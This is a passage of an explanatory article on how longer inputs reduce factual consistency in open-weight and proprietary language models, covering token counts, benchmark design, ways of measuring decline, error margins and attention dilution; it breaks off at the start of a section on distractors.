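# How context length affects factual consistency in open-weight and proprietary language models of similar size

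## Context length, factual consistency and the two kinds of model

People give language models documents and ask questions about them, for example to search contracts, check reports against their sources or find their way around long case files. The answers become less reliable as the supplied text grows, even when it still contains the passage that settles the question. Anthropic calls this effect "context rot" in *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models. It is much less clear whether the effect is stronger in open-weight models, which anyone can download, than in proprietary models, whose weights their developers keep private.

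A supply contract might let the supplier end the agreement on 45 days' written notice. Someone pastes that clause into a text of 1,000 words, about two printed pages, and asks a model how much notice the supplier must give. They then paste it into a text of 30,000 words, about sixty pages, and repeat the question word for word. The right answer is 45 days both times, but the longer text contains far more other material. In a bundle of contracts, that material includes many other periods, such as 30 days to pay an invoice, 60 days to remedy a defect and 90 days' notice under a separate maintenance agreement.

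The model may miss the clause and reply that the text sets no notice period. It may instead report a distractor, a passage that resembles the answer but is wrong, and answer "90 days", which is a real term of the maintenance agreement but irrelevant to the question. The remaining failure is inventing an answer, and testing for it requires deleting the 45-day clause from both texts and asking again. The correct reply is now that the text gives no notice period, but a model may answer "six months", a period found nowhere in the sixty pages.

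A wrong "the text does not say" may prompt the user to check the document. The 90-day error is harder to catch, because anyone who searches the document for "90 days" will find it.

### Consistency with the text and truth about the world

Factual consistency means that a model's answer agrees with the supplied text. If the text doesn't contain the answer, the response should state that. If a supply contract gives the wrong city for the supplier's registered office, a consistent answer repeats the wrong city. If the contract allows 45 days' notice, an answer of 30 days is inconsistent, even if it is a sensible guess because most supply contracts allow 30.

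A correct answer doesn't always show that a model found the relevant passage, because the model may have learned the answer in training. Anthropic describes the context window, the text in front of the model, as a "working memory", and distinguishes it from the much larger body of data the model learned from. Nearly any model asked who wrote *Hamlet* will answer correctly without using the play's title page, even if that page is somewhere in the 30,000 words it was given.

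Two measures cover the failures in the contract example, and each has its own set of questions:

- Retrieval reliability is the share of correct answers among questions that the supplied text does answer.
- Fabrication rate is the share of specific answers among questions that the supplied text cannot answer.

Neither measure is much use alone. A model that always replied "the text does not say" would never fabricate but would also never find a clause, while one that always offered some figure would fabricate whenever the clause was missing, however good it was at finding clauses that exist. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, therefore used separate questions for the two. One set asks for facts that a single document contains, and Roig calls accuracy on it "grounding", which is close to retrieval reliability as defined here. The other set asks either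 about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, so that any specific answer must be an invention, or about an optional detail that a particular document lacks, as with the contract whose notice clause was removed.

A wrong answer counts as a retrieval failure if the text answers the question and as a fabrication if it doesn't. Answering "90 days" therefore lowers retrieval reliability when the 45-day clause is present, but raises the fabrication rate when the clause has been deleted, even though "90 days" appears in the text. Answering "six months" to a question that the text answers is a retrieval failure, even if the model invented the figure.

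### Tokens, context length and the context window

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and capital letters and spaces affect how the text is split. Most developers build their tokenizers by merging strings of characters that often occur together in a large sample of text, so common words tend to be one token each, while rare words break into several. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) count five tokens for "Antidisestablishmentarianism" in Google's Gemini models and nine in Meta's early Llama models.

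Context length is the number of tokens given to the model in one request. The document usually makes up most of it, but the question and any standing instructions count too. The context window is the largest context length that the developer says a model accepts. Developers generally count the reply towards the window as well, and Anthropic includes the reasoning that the model generates before the visible answer.

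OpenAI puts one token at about three-quarters of an English word, so 1,000 words come to about 1,300 tokens and 30,000 words to about 40,000. Both fit easily in a modern window, since Anthropic's newest models accept a million tokens. Overflow therefore did not cause the failures in the contract example. Anthropic's service rejects an input that is too long for the window and returns an error message, but when the input fits, the user gets an answer, right or wrong, with no warning. A model's usable context length is the longest input at which it still meets a stated accuracy level on a stated task. Roig considers the advertised length a poor guide to it.

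The three-quarters rule is only a rough average. Roberts and colleagues compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of material, including essays, technical papers, computer code and the digits of pi. The number of characters per token differed between tokenizers by roughly 20 to 50 per cent, and by more for emojis and strings of numbers. Essays had about 25 per cent more characters per token than technical papers. Contracts were not tested, but their clause numbers and defined terms may put them closer to technical papers.

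The ratio can also differ between two models from one company. In Anthropic's *Models overview*, a million tokens is about 750,000 words for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only about 555,000 for Claude Opus 4.7, which has a new tokenizer. (Anthropic has since released newer models in both lines.) For the lengths discussed here, those ratios give the following counts.

| English words | Tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tokens, Claude Opus 4.7 |
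|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1,300 | about 1,800 |
| 10,000 | about 13,300 | about 18,000 |
| 30,000 | about 40,000 | about 54,000 |

Individual texts can fall outside the range Anthropic announced, which was 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens for Opus 4.7 as for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. In April 2026 the software developer Simon Willison ran Anthropic's standing instructions for Opus 4.7 through the company's own counting tool and got 7,335 tokens for Opus 4.7 and 5,039 for Opus 4.6, a ratio of 1.46. Other comparisons find a narrower spread for English. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026), a paper on how to meter AI services, reports that across the tokenizers it covers, the highest count for identical text was 1.22 times the lowest in English and more than five times the lowest in Tamil and Khmer.

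A fair comparison gives every model the same text, because the same number of tokens can hold different amounts of text for different models. Suppose a tester gives each model 40,000 of its own tokens. By Anthropic's ratios, Sonnet 4.6 then has 30,000 words to search and Opus 4.7 has about 22,000. Other things being equal, the shorter document makes the task easier for Opus 4.7, so its score will appear to hold up better at "40,000 tokens" even if it is no better at the task. Roberts and colleagues draw a similar lesson for context windows and advise against directly comparing the stated limits of different models.

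Tokens are also easier to count for models with public tokenizers. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026), a study of how tokenizers disadvantage speakers of Indian languages, ran the tokenizers of several open-weight models, including Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-Nemo, and two public OpenAI tokenizers. It left out Claude and Gemini, which have no public tokenizer. Testers have to use the developer's own token-counting service for those models.

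### Open-weight and proprietary models

A model's parameters, also called weights, store what it has learned. They are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts step by step and that then stay fixed while the model is in use. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) describe them as the values that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. People often call such models "open source", but that usually overstates how open they are. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the typical release leaves out the training data and the software that produced the model, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Licences also differ, and some forbid certain uses. Tse and colleagues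 therefore treat openness as a spectrum. For comparing how models handle context length, it is enough to know whether the public can obtain the parameters.

The developer of a proprietary model withholds its parameters. Users send their text to the developer's service, or to a host the developer has licensed, and get the reply back. Claude, for example, is available from Anthropic and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Many companies also run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so the way a user reaches a model does not determine its category. The developer's identity does not determine it either, because OpenAI has released both kinds. According to Roberts and colleagues, its open-weight gpt-oss models share a tokenizer with the proprietary GPT-5, so a given text has the same length in tokens for both.

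An open-weight model gives testers more information and control than a proprietary one. They can see how many parameters it has, keep an exact copy, and run the same test on it a year later. Tse and colleagues count the developer's inability to withdraw a release among the main difficulties in managing the risks of open weights, but it is convenient for measurement. With a proprietary model, testers see only the input and output text.

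### Two ways to count size

A comparison of models of similar size has to specify whether size means total or active parameters, because the two differ in many recent models. Total parameters are all the numbers stored in the model, and active parameters are the ones it uses for any one token. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the parameters belong to separate blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks only a few experts for each token.

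Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 80 billion parameters in total, of which 3 billion are active. Qwen 2.5 72B, an older model from the same company, is dense, so all 72 billion of its parameters are active. The two are close in total size, but the older model has 24 times as many active parameters. The total largely determines how much memory a model needs, while the active number has more to do with how much computation each token takes. Models that match on one count can differ greatly on the other, and it is not obvious in advance which count is better for comparing models on a task such as finding a clause in sixty pages of contracts.

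### The question in exact terms

Write A(*L*) for a model's score on one task when the supplied text is *L* words long. Plotted against length, these scores form the model's degradation curve, and the decline over the range at issue is

A(1,000) − A(30,000).

The question is whether this difference is larger for an open-weight model than for a proprietary model of equal size, given the same texts and questions. For the fabrication rate, the sign is reversed because a higher rate is worse, so the comparison is of how much the rate rises.

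It is easy to confuse how much a model's score falls on longer texts with how good the model is. Suppose, with invented figures, that an open-weight model scores 80 per cent on a 1,000-word text and 76 per cent on a 30,000-word one, while a proprietary model scores 96 and 88. The proprietary model is better at both lengths, but its score falls by eight points and the open-weight model's by four. A test at 30,000 words alone would show the proprietary model 12 points ahead, but not that its lead had been 16 points at 1,000 words.

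Equal size is the hardest condition to meet because proprietary developers rarely publish total or active parameter counts.

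## How tests isolate the effect of length and score the decline

Subtracting A(30,000) from A(1,000) gives the effect of length only if nothing else changed between the two tests. This is rarely true of ordinary documents. Questions about a sixty-page contract tend to be harder than questions about a two-page one, so a lower score could come from the extra length or the harder questions. Testers therefore build the long texts themselves. They keep the same question and the passage that answers it, and add other material around the passage to reach each test length.

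### Building the texts

For the supply contract, a tester might write versions of the text around the 45-day clause at 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 words. Every model should get the same versions. For this reason, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses lengths set in characters rather than tokens, from 10,000 to a million.

The added material can be filler, such as essays on unrelated subjects, or distractors, such as clauses with other notice periods. Filler comes close to testing length alone. Distractors also add wrong answers that the model could pick, so both the length and the wrong answers can lower the score. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the passage containing the answer in the text throughout. Passages retrieved by a search for the question lowered scores more than the same number of random passages did, and the gap grew as the text got longer.

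Comparing similar and unrelated passages of equal length separates the effect of competing content from that of length. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026), replacing similar passages with unrelated ones raised a Qwen model's score by 4.5 points when each passage had 50 words, but made no difference when each had 80. Longer passages may include enough surrounding text to show which one answers the question. The type of filler can also matter. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) tested four kinds of irrelevant padding that lengthened the prompts to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens. Some models coped with most of the padding but did much worse when it was English prose.

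The tester also has to vary the clause's position, since models find a passage more easily in some places than in others. If the clause always comes last, the test measures only how well the model finds a passage at the end of the text.

Two extra runs make the scores easier to interpret. One gives the model the question with no text at all, and the other gives it the question and the clause alone. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, combines them into the share of the possible benefit that a model gets from the long text:

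(score with long text − score with no text) / (score with clause alone − score with no text).

Suppose two models both score 60 per cent with the long text and 90 per cent with the clause alone. If the first scores 10 per cent with no text, the long text gains it 50 of the 80 points that the clause alone does, or 63 per cent. If the second scores 50 per cent with no text, it gains only 10 of 40 points, or 25 per cent. The ratio is meaningless when a model scores no better with the clause alone than with no text, and Xia leaves out groups of questions where this happens.

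To measure the fabrication rate, testers replace the clause with filler of the same word count, so the length stays constant. The scoring rule must also stay the same at every length. A rule that accepts only "45 days" would penalize a model that starts answering in full sentences when the text is long, even if it still finds the clause.

### Needles in haystacks

The best-known test of this kind is the needle in a haystack, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. *NIAH*, a documentation page for the evaluation toolkit LOOM-Scope, describes how it works. The tester hides a random fact (the needle) in a long text (the haystack) and asks the model for it, then repeats this with different needle depths and haystack lengths. The classic needle is a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco, and the classic haystack is a set of Paul Graham's essays.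 Someone who tried this on GPT-4 reported in *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that the model found the sentence every time in texts of 60,000 to 120,000 tokens.

That is a low bar. The question repeats words from the needle, and little else in the essays resembles it. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, kept the adjustable length but made the work harder, with 13 tasks of four kinds:

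- Retrieval with several needles, where the model must pick the right one or report them all. In the hardest version the entire haystack consists of other needles.
- Variable tracking, where scattered statements say that X1 is 12345, that X2 equals X1 and so on, and the model must list every name with that value.
- Aggregation, where the model must name the most common words in a long list.
- Question answering, where the paragraph with the answer sits among paragraphs from the same collection of questions.

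RULER tested 17 models with 500 examples per task at each length. Nearly all the models found the plain needle almost perfectly, but scores on the full set of tasks fell for nearly all of them as the input grew longer. The pass mark was 85.6 per cent, the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens. Every model claimed a window of at least 32,000 tokens, but only 10 stayed above the pass mark at that length. The scores are averages and cover some of the models, all from 2024 or earlier.

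| Model | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Longest length above 85.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.7 | 95.9 | 94.4 | over 128,000 |
| GPT-4 | 96.6 | 93.2 | 81.2 | 64,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 94.8 | 66.6 | 64,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.5 | 87.4 | 77.0 | 32,000 |
| Mistral v0.2 7B | 93.6 | 75.4 | 13.8 | 16,000 |
| LWM 7B | 82.3 | 69.1 | 65.0 | under 4,000 |

Hsieh and colleagues examined the errors of one open-weight model, Yi-34B, in more detail. Filling the haystack with other needles lowered its score by about 40 points at 256,000 tokens. On question answering, its score fell towards the level it reached without any text.

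RULER covers only part of factual consistency. Its prompts supply the opening words of the answer so that models don't refuse, and an answer counts as correct if it contains the target. The test therefore doesn't check whether a model will say that the text lacks the answer, and it can't measure how often models fabricate one. It also gives one score per length without breaking results down by position. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer set of long-context tests, replaced RULER's aggregation tasks because the leading models had reached the top of the scale.

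Removing the words a needle shares with the question also makes it harder to find. According to *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), a needle in the NoLiMa test (short for "no literal matching") might be the statement that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. NoLiMa puts each needle at 26 fixed positions.

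A model's apparent decline depends heavily on which of these tasks the tester picks. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) includes scores for two unmodified open-weight models on three of the tasks.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B, 4,000 → 32,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B, 4,000 → 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, several needles to report | 85.0 → 86.8 | 93.8 → 99.2 |
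| RULER, question answering | 86.4 → 77.0 | 85.2 → 75.4 |
| NoLiMa | 36.7 → 17.2 | 30.6 → 4.0 |

Neither model declines on the needle-retrieval tests. They lose almost the same number of points on question answering, but on NoLiMa the Qwen3 model loses 27 points and the other model loses 20. A comparison of an open-weight and a proprietary model could likewise show a tie or a clear gap, depending on the task.

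### A controlled study of question answering

*Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) is a small study that illustrates the basic design. It uses 200 questions from each of two public collections, SQuAD and HotpotQA. The answer to each SQuAD question is a single span of text in one passage. HotpotQA questions are multi-hop, meaning that the reader must combine facts from more than one document.

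For each question, the researchers cut out a window of up to 256 tokens around the answer. They then added 128-token chunks from other questions' texts in front of it until the input reached 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and discarded any chunk that contained the answer. They call these chunks distractors, but most are closer to filler, since they come from texts on other subjects. They tested two proprietary models, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer after minor differences in form were removed.

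| Model and questions | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, HotpotQA | 57.5 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 30.5 | 27.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, HotpotQA | 50.5 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4.1, SQuAD | 63.5 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 57.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, SQuAD | 54.5 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 52.0 | 2.5 |

Scores fell far more on multi-hop questions. In Dhara and Sheth's results, the HotpotQA drop was about four times the SQuAD drop for GPT-4.1 and about ten times for the mini model, although they describe it as nearly twice. The mini model also lost slightly less than GPT-4.1 on HotpotQA, although they write that it lost slightly more.

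The contrast is large enough to hold despite these errors, but its cause is less certain. The 256-token window always includes the answer, but it may omit the other fact that a multi-hop question depends on. The models may therefore have been partly guessing on some HotpotQA questions from the start, and guesses may be easier to disrupt than answers the text fully supports. The window also came last every time, so the study tested only one position. 2,048 tokens is about 1,500 words, near the short end of the 1,000-to-30,000-word range.

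### How a test can miss the decline

*Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* (Ponnusamy, Chandran and Hossain, 2026) found almost no decline in a test with much longer inputs. The researchers asked three open-weight models 200 general-knowledge questions, first with no accompanying text and then after up to 15,000 words of irrelevant text.

| Model | Wrong answers, no text | Wrong answers, 15,000 words | Accuracy |
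|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3 | 4 | 98.5% → 98% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 2 | 5 | 99% → 97.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 | 3 | 99.5% → 98.5% |

The models answered nearly every question correctly without any supplied text, so they were relying on what they had learned in training. The test therefore measured whether 15,000 irrelevant words disrupt recall of that knowledge. Scores of this kind can't show whether a model can still find a clause among those words.

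The changes are also tiny, at one, three and two answers out of 200, though more individual answers than that switched between right and wrong. Qwen1.5-14B made two errors with no text and five at 15,000 words. It answered one of the original two questions correctly at all three longer lengths, so at least four of the five errors were new. Ponnusamy and colleagues also ran a needle test, with the fact at the start, middle or end. The models found it at every length, so the test can't reveal any decline that begins before 15,000 words.

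Testers can guard against answers from memory by using invented facts, such as a made-up notice period, or by screening the questions. In *100-LongBench*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) first asked the model each question without its text and discarded any question on which it scored above a set threshold. Screening matters when comparing two models because one may remember more answers. Its score would then fall less on long texts, even if it was no better at reading them.

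### Ways to measure the decline

Suppose, using invented figures, that model A's score falls from 95 to 85 per cent as the context grows from 1,000 to 30,000 words, and model B's falls from 70 to 63 per cent. Which model declines more depends on the measure.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop: short score minus long score | 10 points | 7 points |
| Retention ratio: long score divided by short score | 89.5% | 90.0% |
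| Change in error rate: errors on long texts compared with short | 5% → 15%, three times as many | 30% → 37%, 1.2 times as many |

Model A's score falls by more points and its errors triple, yet A and Model B keep almost the same share of their original scores. A user who relied on A would notice the change most, because its errors were rare before. On long texts, B still makes more than twice as many errors as A.

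In psychology, *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a study of why repeated statements seem truer, explains that two factors can appear to interact on one scale and simply add up on another. *Discourse on measurement* gives the example of memory experiments, where equal changes in the strength of a memory can produce unequal changes in the chance of recalling it. The same can happen with language models. Model A's odds of a right answer fall from 19 to 1 to about 5.7 to 1, a factor of 3.4, which lowers its score by 10 points, from 95 to 85 per cent. If long texts cut model B's odds by the same factor, its score would drop by 29 points, from 70 to 41 per cent.

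Readers can't tell from percentages alone which scale is the right one. If two models start from the same score, the scales agree on which declined more, because the model with the lower long-text score does worse on every measure. If the starting scores differ, papers need to publish both the short-text and long-text scores so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

Yang and colleagues show that models can rank differently on average score and on decline. Their LongScore is the retention ratio minus one, with the average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens as the baseline. Among four open-weight models, Qwen2.5-14B had the highest average score on texts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens but the worst LongScore, a loss of 31 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B had the third-highest average score and the best LongScore, a loss of 17 per cent.

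Usable context length reduces the curve to a single figure. It suits a buyer who needs, for example, 80 per cent accuracy, but it is a poor measure of decline. At that threshold, A is usable at 30,000 words, while B isn't usable even at 1,000. In the RULER results, LWM lost 13 points between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens and Mistral lost 18, but Mistral has a usable length of 16,000 tokens, while LWM never reaches the pass mark.

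The area under the degradation curve uses the lengths in between as well. Huang and colleagues compute it by joining the measured points with straight lines. For lengths *L*₀, *L*₁ and so on up to *L*ₙ,

area = Σ (*L*ᵢ₊₁ − *L*ᵢ) × [A(*L*ᵢ) + A(*L*ᵢ₊₁)] / 2, divided by (*L*ₙ − *L*₀),

where the sum runs over each pair of neighbouring lengths. The formula averages the two scores at the ends of each stretch, weights that average by the length of the stretch and divides by the whole range. The result is the model's average score along the curve.

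Two models could both fall from 95 per cent at 1,000 words to 85 per cent at 30,000, but at 10,000 words one might still score 94 while the other has already dropped to 86. Their absolute drops are the same, but their areas are 91 and 87 because the first model holds up for longer. The area still depends on starting level, however. With only two lengths measured, models A and B from the table get areas of 90 and 66.5, mostly because A scores higher at both lengths.

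The choice of lengths also affects the area. ATLAS doubles the length at each step from 8,000 tokens to a million, so the final step covers half of the range and gets half of the weight. The range from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens gets about 2 per cent, so a model could do badly on sixty-page documents and lose very little of its million-token score.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Model A's score dropped 10 points and Model B's dropped 7. Whether that 3-point gap reflects a real difference between the models depends on how many questions the tester asked, because a different sample of questions would have given slightly different scores.

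Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard calculation. For questions marked right or wrong, the variance of a score *p* on *n* independent questions is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The difference between two declines involves four scores, two models at two lengths each, and their variances add up. If each score comes from its own 200 questions, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent level is

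1.96 × √[(0.0475 + 0.1275 + 0.2100 + 0.2331) / 200] ≈ 0.11.

A's decline is 3 points larger than B's, plus or minus 11, so A might decline by anywhere from 14 points more than B to 8 points less. The same calculation for the two GPT-4.1 models on HotpotQA gives a difference of 2.5 points, plus or minus 13, so the study doesn't show which of them declines less as length increases.

Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 2,600 questions for each of the four scores. A test of that size will detect a true difference of 3 points only about half the time. For an 80 per cent chance of detection, Miller's sample-size formula gives about 5,400 questions per score.

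Asking both models the same questions at both lengths can considerably reduce the margin of error and the number of questions needed. Hard questions then lower all four scores, and much of that shared effect cancels out in the subtraction. The tester tracks how each answer changes instead of comparing four averages. For example, 24 of A's 200 answers might go from right to wrong on the long text and 4 from wrong to right, while for B the figures are 24 and 10. The declines are still 10 and 7 points, but the margin of error on the difference between them falls from 11 points to about 7.5, and reaching plus or minus 3 takes about 1,300 questions. This assumes the two models' changes are unrelated. If they tend to go from right to wrong on the same questions, the margin shrinks further.

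Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the benefit of testing models on the same questions across many pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference between two typical models was 11 points with separate questions and 8 with shared ones. Also averaging several answers to each question reduced it to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging helps because a model often gives different answers to the same question, and Wang found that this randomness usually adds more noise to the scores than the choice of questions does.

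Setting the model's temperature to zero makes its replies more stable, because it always picks its most likely next token. Dhara and Sheth did this, but Miller advises against it. A question that the model would get right 60 per cent of the time may then count as fully right, and one it would get right 40 per cent of the time as fully wrong. This increases the differences between questions and can also shift the average score.

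All these figures are valid only if the questions are independent, and in tests of long texts they often are not. Writing 20 questions about one contract takes less work than assembling 20 contracts, and testers may reuse the same filler many times. If a contract confuses a model, it can get all 20 answers wrong. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the margin of error. The problem may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing (2026), which found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. With errors of that size, a published margin of 3 points should be between 5 and 7.5.

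## Why longer inputs produce more errors

A language model combines information from different parts of a text through attention. Before producing each token of its answer, the model scores every earlier token for how relevant it seems, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of what the tokens contribute. In a longer text, more tokens share the same total weight. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) calls this effect dilution.

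### How added tokens dilute attention

Most models turn scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for all tokens. Suppose that one token holds the answer, such as the "45" in the notice clause, and that it scores *d* points more than each of *n* other tokens, which all score the same. Its weight is then

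*e*ᵈ / (*e*ᵈ + *n*).

If the answer token's attention score exceeds every other token's by a margin of *d* = 8, it receives an attention weight of about 0.70 when there are 1,300 other tokens, or about 1,000 words. With 40,000 other tokens, or about 30,000 words, the same margin gives it a weight of about 0.07. Keeping the weight at 0.70 would require a margin of about 11.4.

The weight falls to one half when *n* equals *e*ᵈ, so each extra point of margin multiplies the length at which this happens by about 2.7. That length is about 150 tokens for a margin of 5, about 3,000 for a margin of 8 and about 22,000 for a margin of 10. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured real margins in the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B in *The First Drop of Ink*. The passage with the answer scored 7 to 10 points above unrelated filler, so 8 is a realistic value.

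Training can widen the margin between attention scores only up to a limit. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) proves this when the numbers that produce the scores are bounded. The scores then stay within a fixed range, so in a long enough text no token can hold nearly all the attention weight. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) also proves that attention spreads out as the number of tokens grows, and attributes the effect to the softmax function.

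The formula describes a single attention calculation, but a model makes many. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate weighted averages. Gao and colleagues estimate that only 1 to 2 per cent of heads fetch relevant information from the text. The other tokens also have different scores. The first few often become attention sinks, which absorb weight whatever the question is. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports that a model with ordinary fine-tuning put only 13.5 per cent of its attention on the content of the context.

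A smaller attention weight on relevant tokens doesn't always change the answer. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* points out that a model can learn to cancel what irrelevant tokens contribute and rescale the rest, which preserves the relevant content.

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to pick the document that best answers a question. Given 500 documents, or about 45,000 tokens, the model picked the right one for 95.8 per cent of questions from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries. Given 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, it picked the right one for only 0.2 per cent. As the collection grew, the right document's share of the attention output in one layer fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Irrelevant documents took its place, while the total size of the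 output stayed about the same. Some attention heads still gave the right document the top score more often than the model picked it.

Dilution explains only part of this drop. The score of an ordinary search program, which rates each document separately, also fell from 95.5 to 20.2 per cent, presumably because a larger collection contains more near-misses. Gollapudi and colleagues then multiplied their model's attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the collection's size, and limited how many documents some layers could attend to. With these changes, the model's score on the largest collection rose to 20.0 per cent, almost matching the search program's.

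*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) credits the idea of scaling scores by length to Nakanishi (2025). In the formula, multiplying the scores by the logarithm of *n* turns *e*ᵈ into *n*ᵏ, where *k* is proportional to the margin. If *k* is greater than 1, the answer token's weight rises with length instead of falling. However, when Gao and colleagues sharpened attention in the already trained Llama 3.1 8B by dividing its scores by 0.9, which widens every margin by a ninth, its accuracy dropped. They think the model had adapted to unscaled scores during training.

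### Where the evidence is and how long it is

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) provides the best-known evidence that the position of information in the input affects accuracy. Liu and colleagues moved the document that answered a question to different places among distractor documents. They also gave models long lists of key-value pairs and asked for the value of a given key. According to the summary in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), a later study of questions that need several documents, accuracy was highest when the evidence came near the beginning or the end and lowest when it came in the middle, and no model did equally well at every position.

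In a longer text, more of the content is far from both the beginning and the end. Every clause in a two-page text is within a page of one or the other, while most clauses in a sixty-page bundle of contracts are many pages from both.

Training may partly explain these errors. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) suggests that ordinary long-text training doesn't teach models that any position can hold crucial information. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on questions about segments of about 128 tokens within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. They report that the resulting model lost far less information from the middle of long texts.

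The length of the evidence also affects accuracy. *Lost in the Haystack* (Bianchi, Koretsky et al., 2025) tested seven models on short, medium and long versions of the evidence, placed among roughly 20,000 tokens of distractors. For a biomedical question about a genetic variant, the short version was one sentence stating the answer. The medium version added the database query behind that sentence, and the long version also added the rows it returned. The table gives accuracy on the biomedical questions, averaged over positions where there were distractors.

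| Model | Short evidence alone | Short evidence among distractors | Long evidence among distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 77% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 98% | 74% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 48% | 73% |

All three models could answer from the short version alone, so it contained enough evidence. They often missed that evidence among distractors, and its position made a large difference, although the middle was not the worst place in this test. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 94 per cent with the short version at the start of the input and 33 per cent with it near the end. With the long version, its score fell from 84 to 65 per cent between the same positions.

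Dilution would produce a pattern like this. If *m* tokens of evidence each have the margin *d*, their combined weight with *n* other tokens is *m*·*e*ᵈ / (*m*·*e*ᵈ + *n*). With a margin of 8 and 40,000 other tokens, one token of evidence gets 0.07 of the weight, ten get 0.43 and fifty get 0.79. Bianchi and colleagues also suspect that longer evidence stands out because it contains more relevant tokens. But the database rows also repeat the answer, and the long version takes up a larger share of the input, so we can't tell from this study how much of the gain comes from length. In a separate test with up to 75,000 tokens of distractors, Gemini 2.0 Flash still did better with long evidence than with short.

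The 45-day clause is one sentence, so it resembles the short version. A contract that explained the notice period in a full paragraph would probably be easier for a model to answer from.

### Questions that share no words with the evidence

Scores fall steeply with length on NoLiMa, a test that Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) introduced because models can exploit words shared by the question and the needle in ordinary needle tests. In an invented example, if the lack of shared words narrowed the attention margin from 8 to 5, the answer token's weight would fall from 0.70 to 0.10 in the 1,000-word text and from 0.07 to below 0.004 in the 30,000-word text.

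*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* includes a version of NoLiMa with easier and harder questions about the same needle, the fact hidden in the text. For example, the text might mention that a character is lactose intolerant. The easier, direct question asks about milk. The harder, indirect one asks who cannot drink a cappuccino, so the model also has to know that a cappuccino contains milk. The table compares texts of 10,000 and 200,000 characters, very roughly 1,700 and 33,000 words.

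| Model | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% → 100% | 100% → 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% → 100% | 88% → 50% |

Each score comes from only 16 questions, so GPT-4.1's decline means it got one fewer right. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each got six fewer right. A test with only direct questions would have shown no decline in any of the four models.

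People who consult a contract often don't know its wording. Someone might ask how soon the supplier can "walk away" when the clause uses the words "terminate" and "written notice." A tester who copies the clause's terms into the question may miss a drop in accuracy on longer inputs that these users would encounter.

### Distractors

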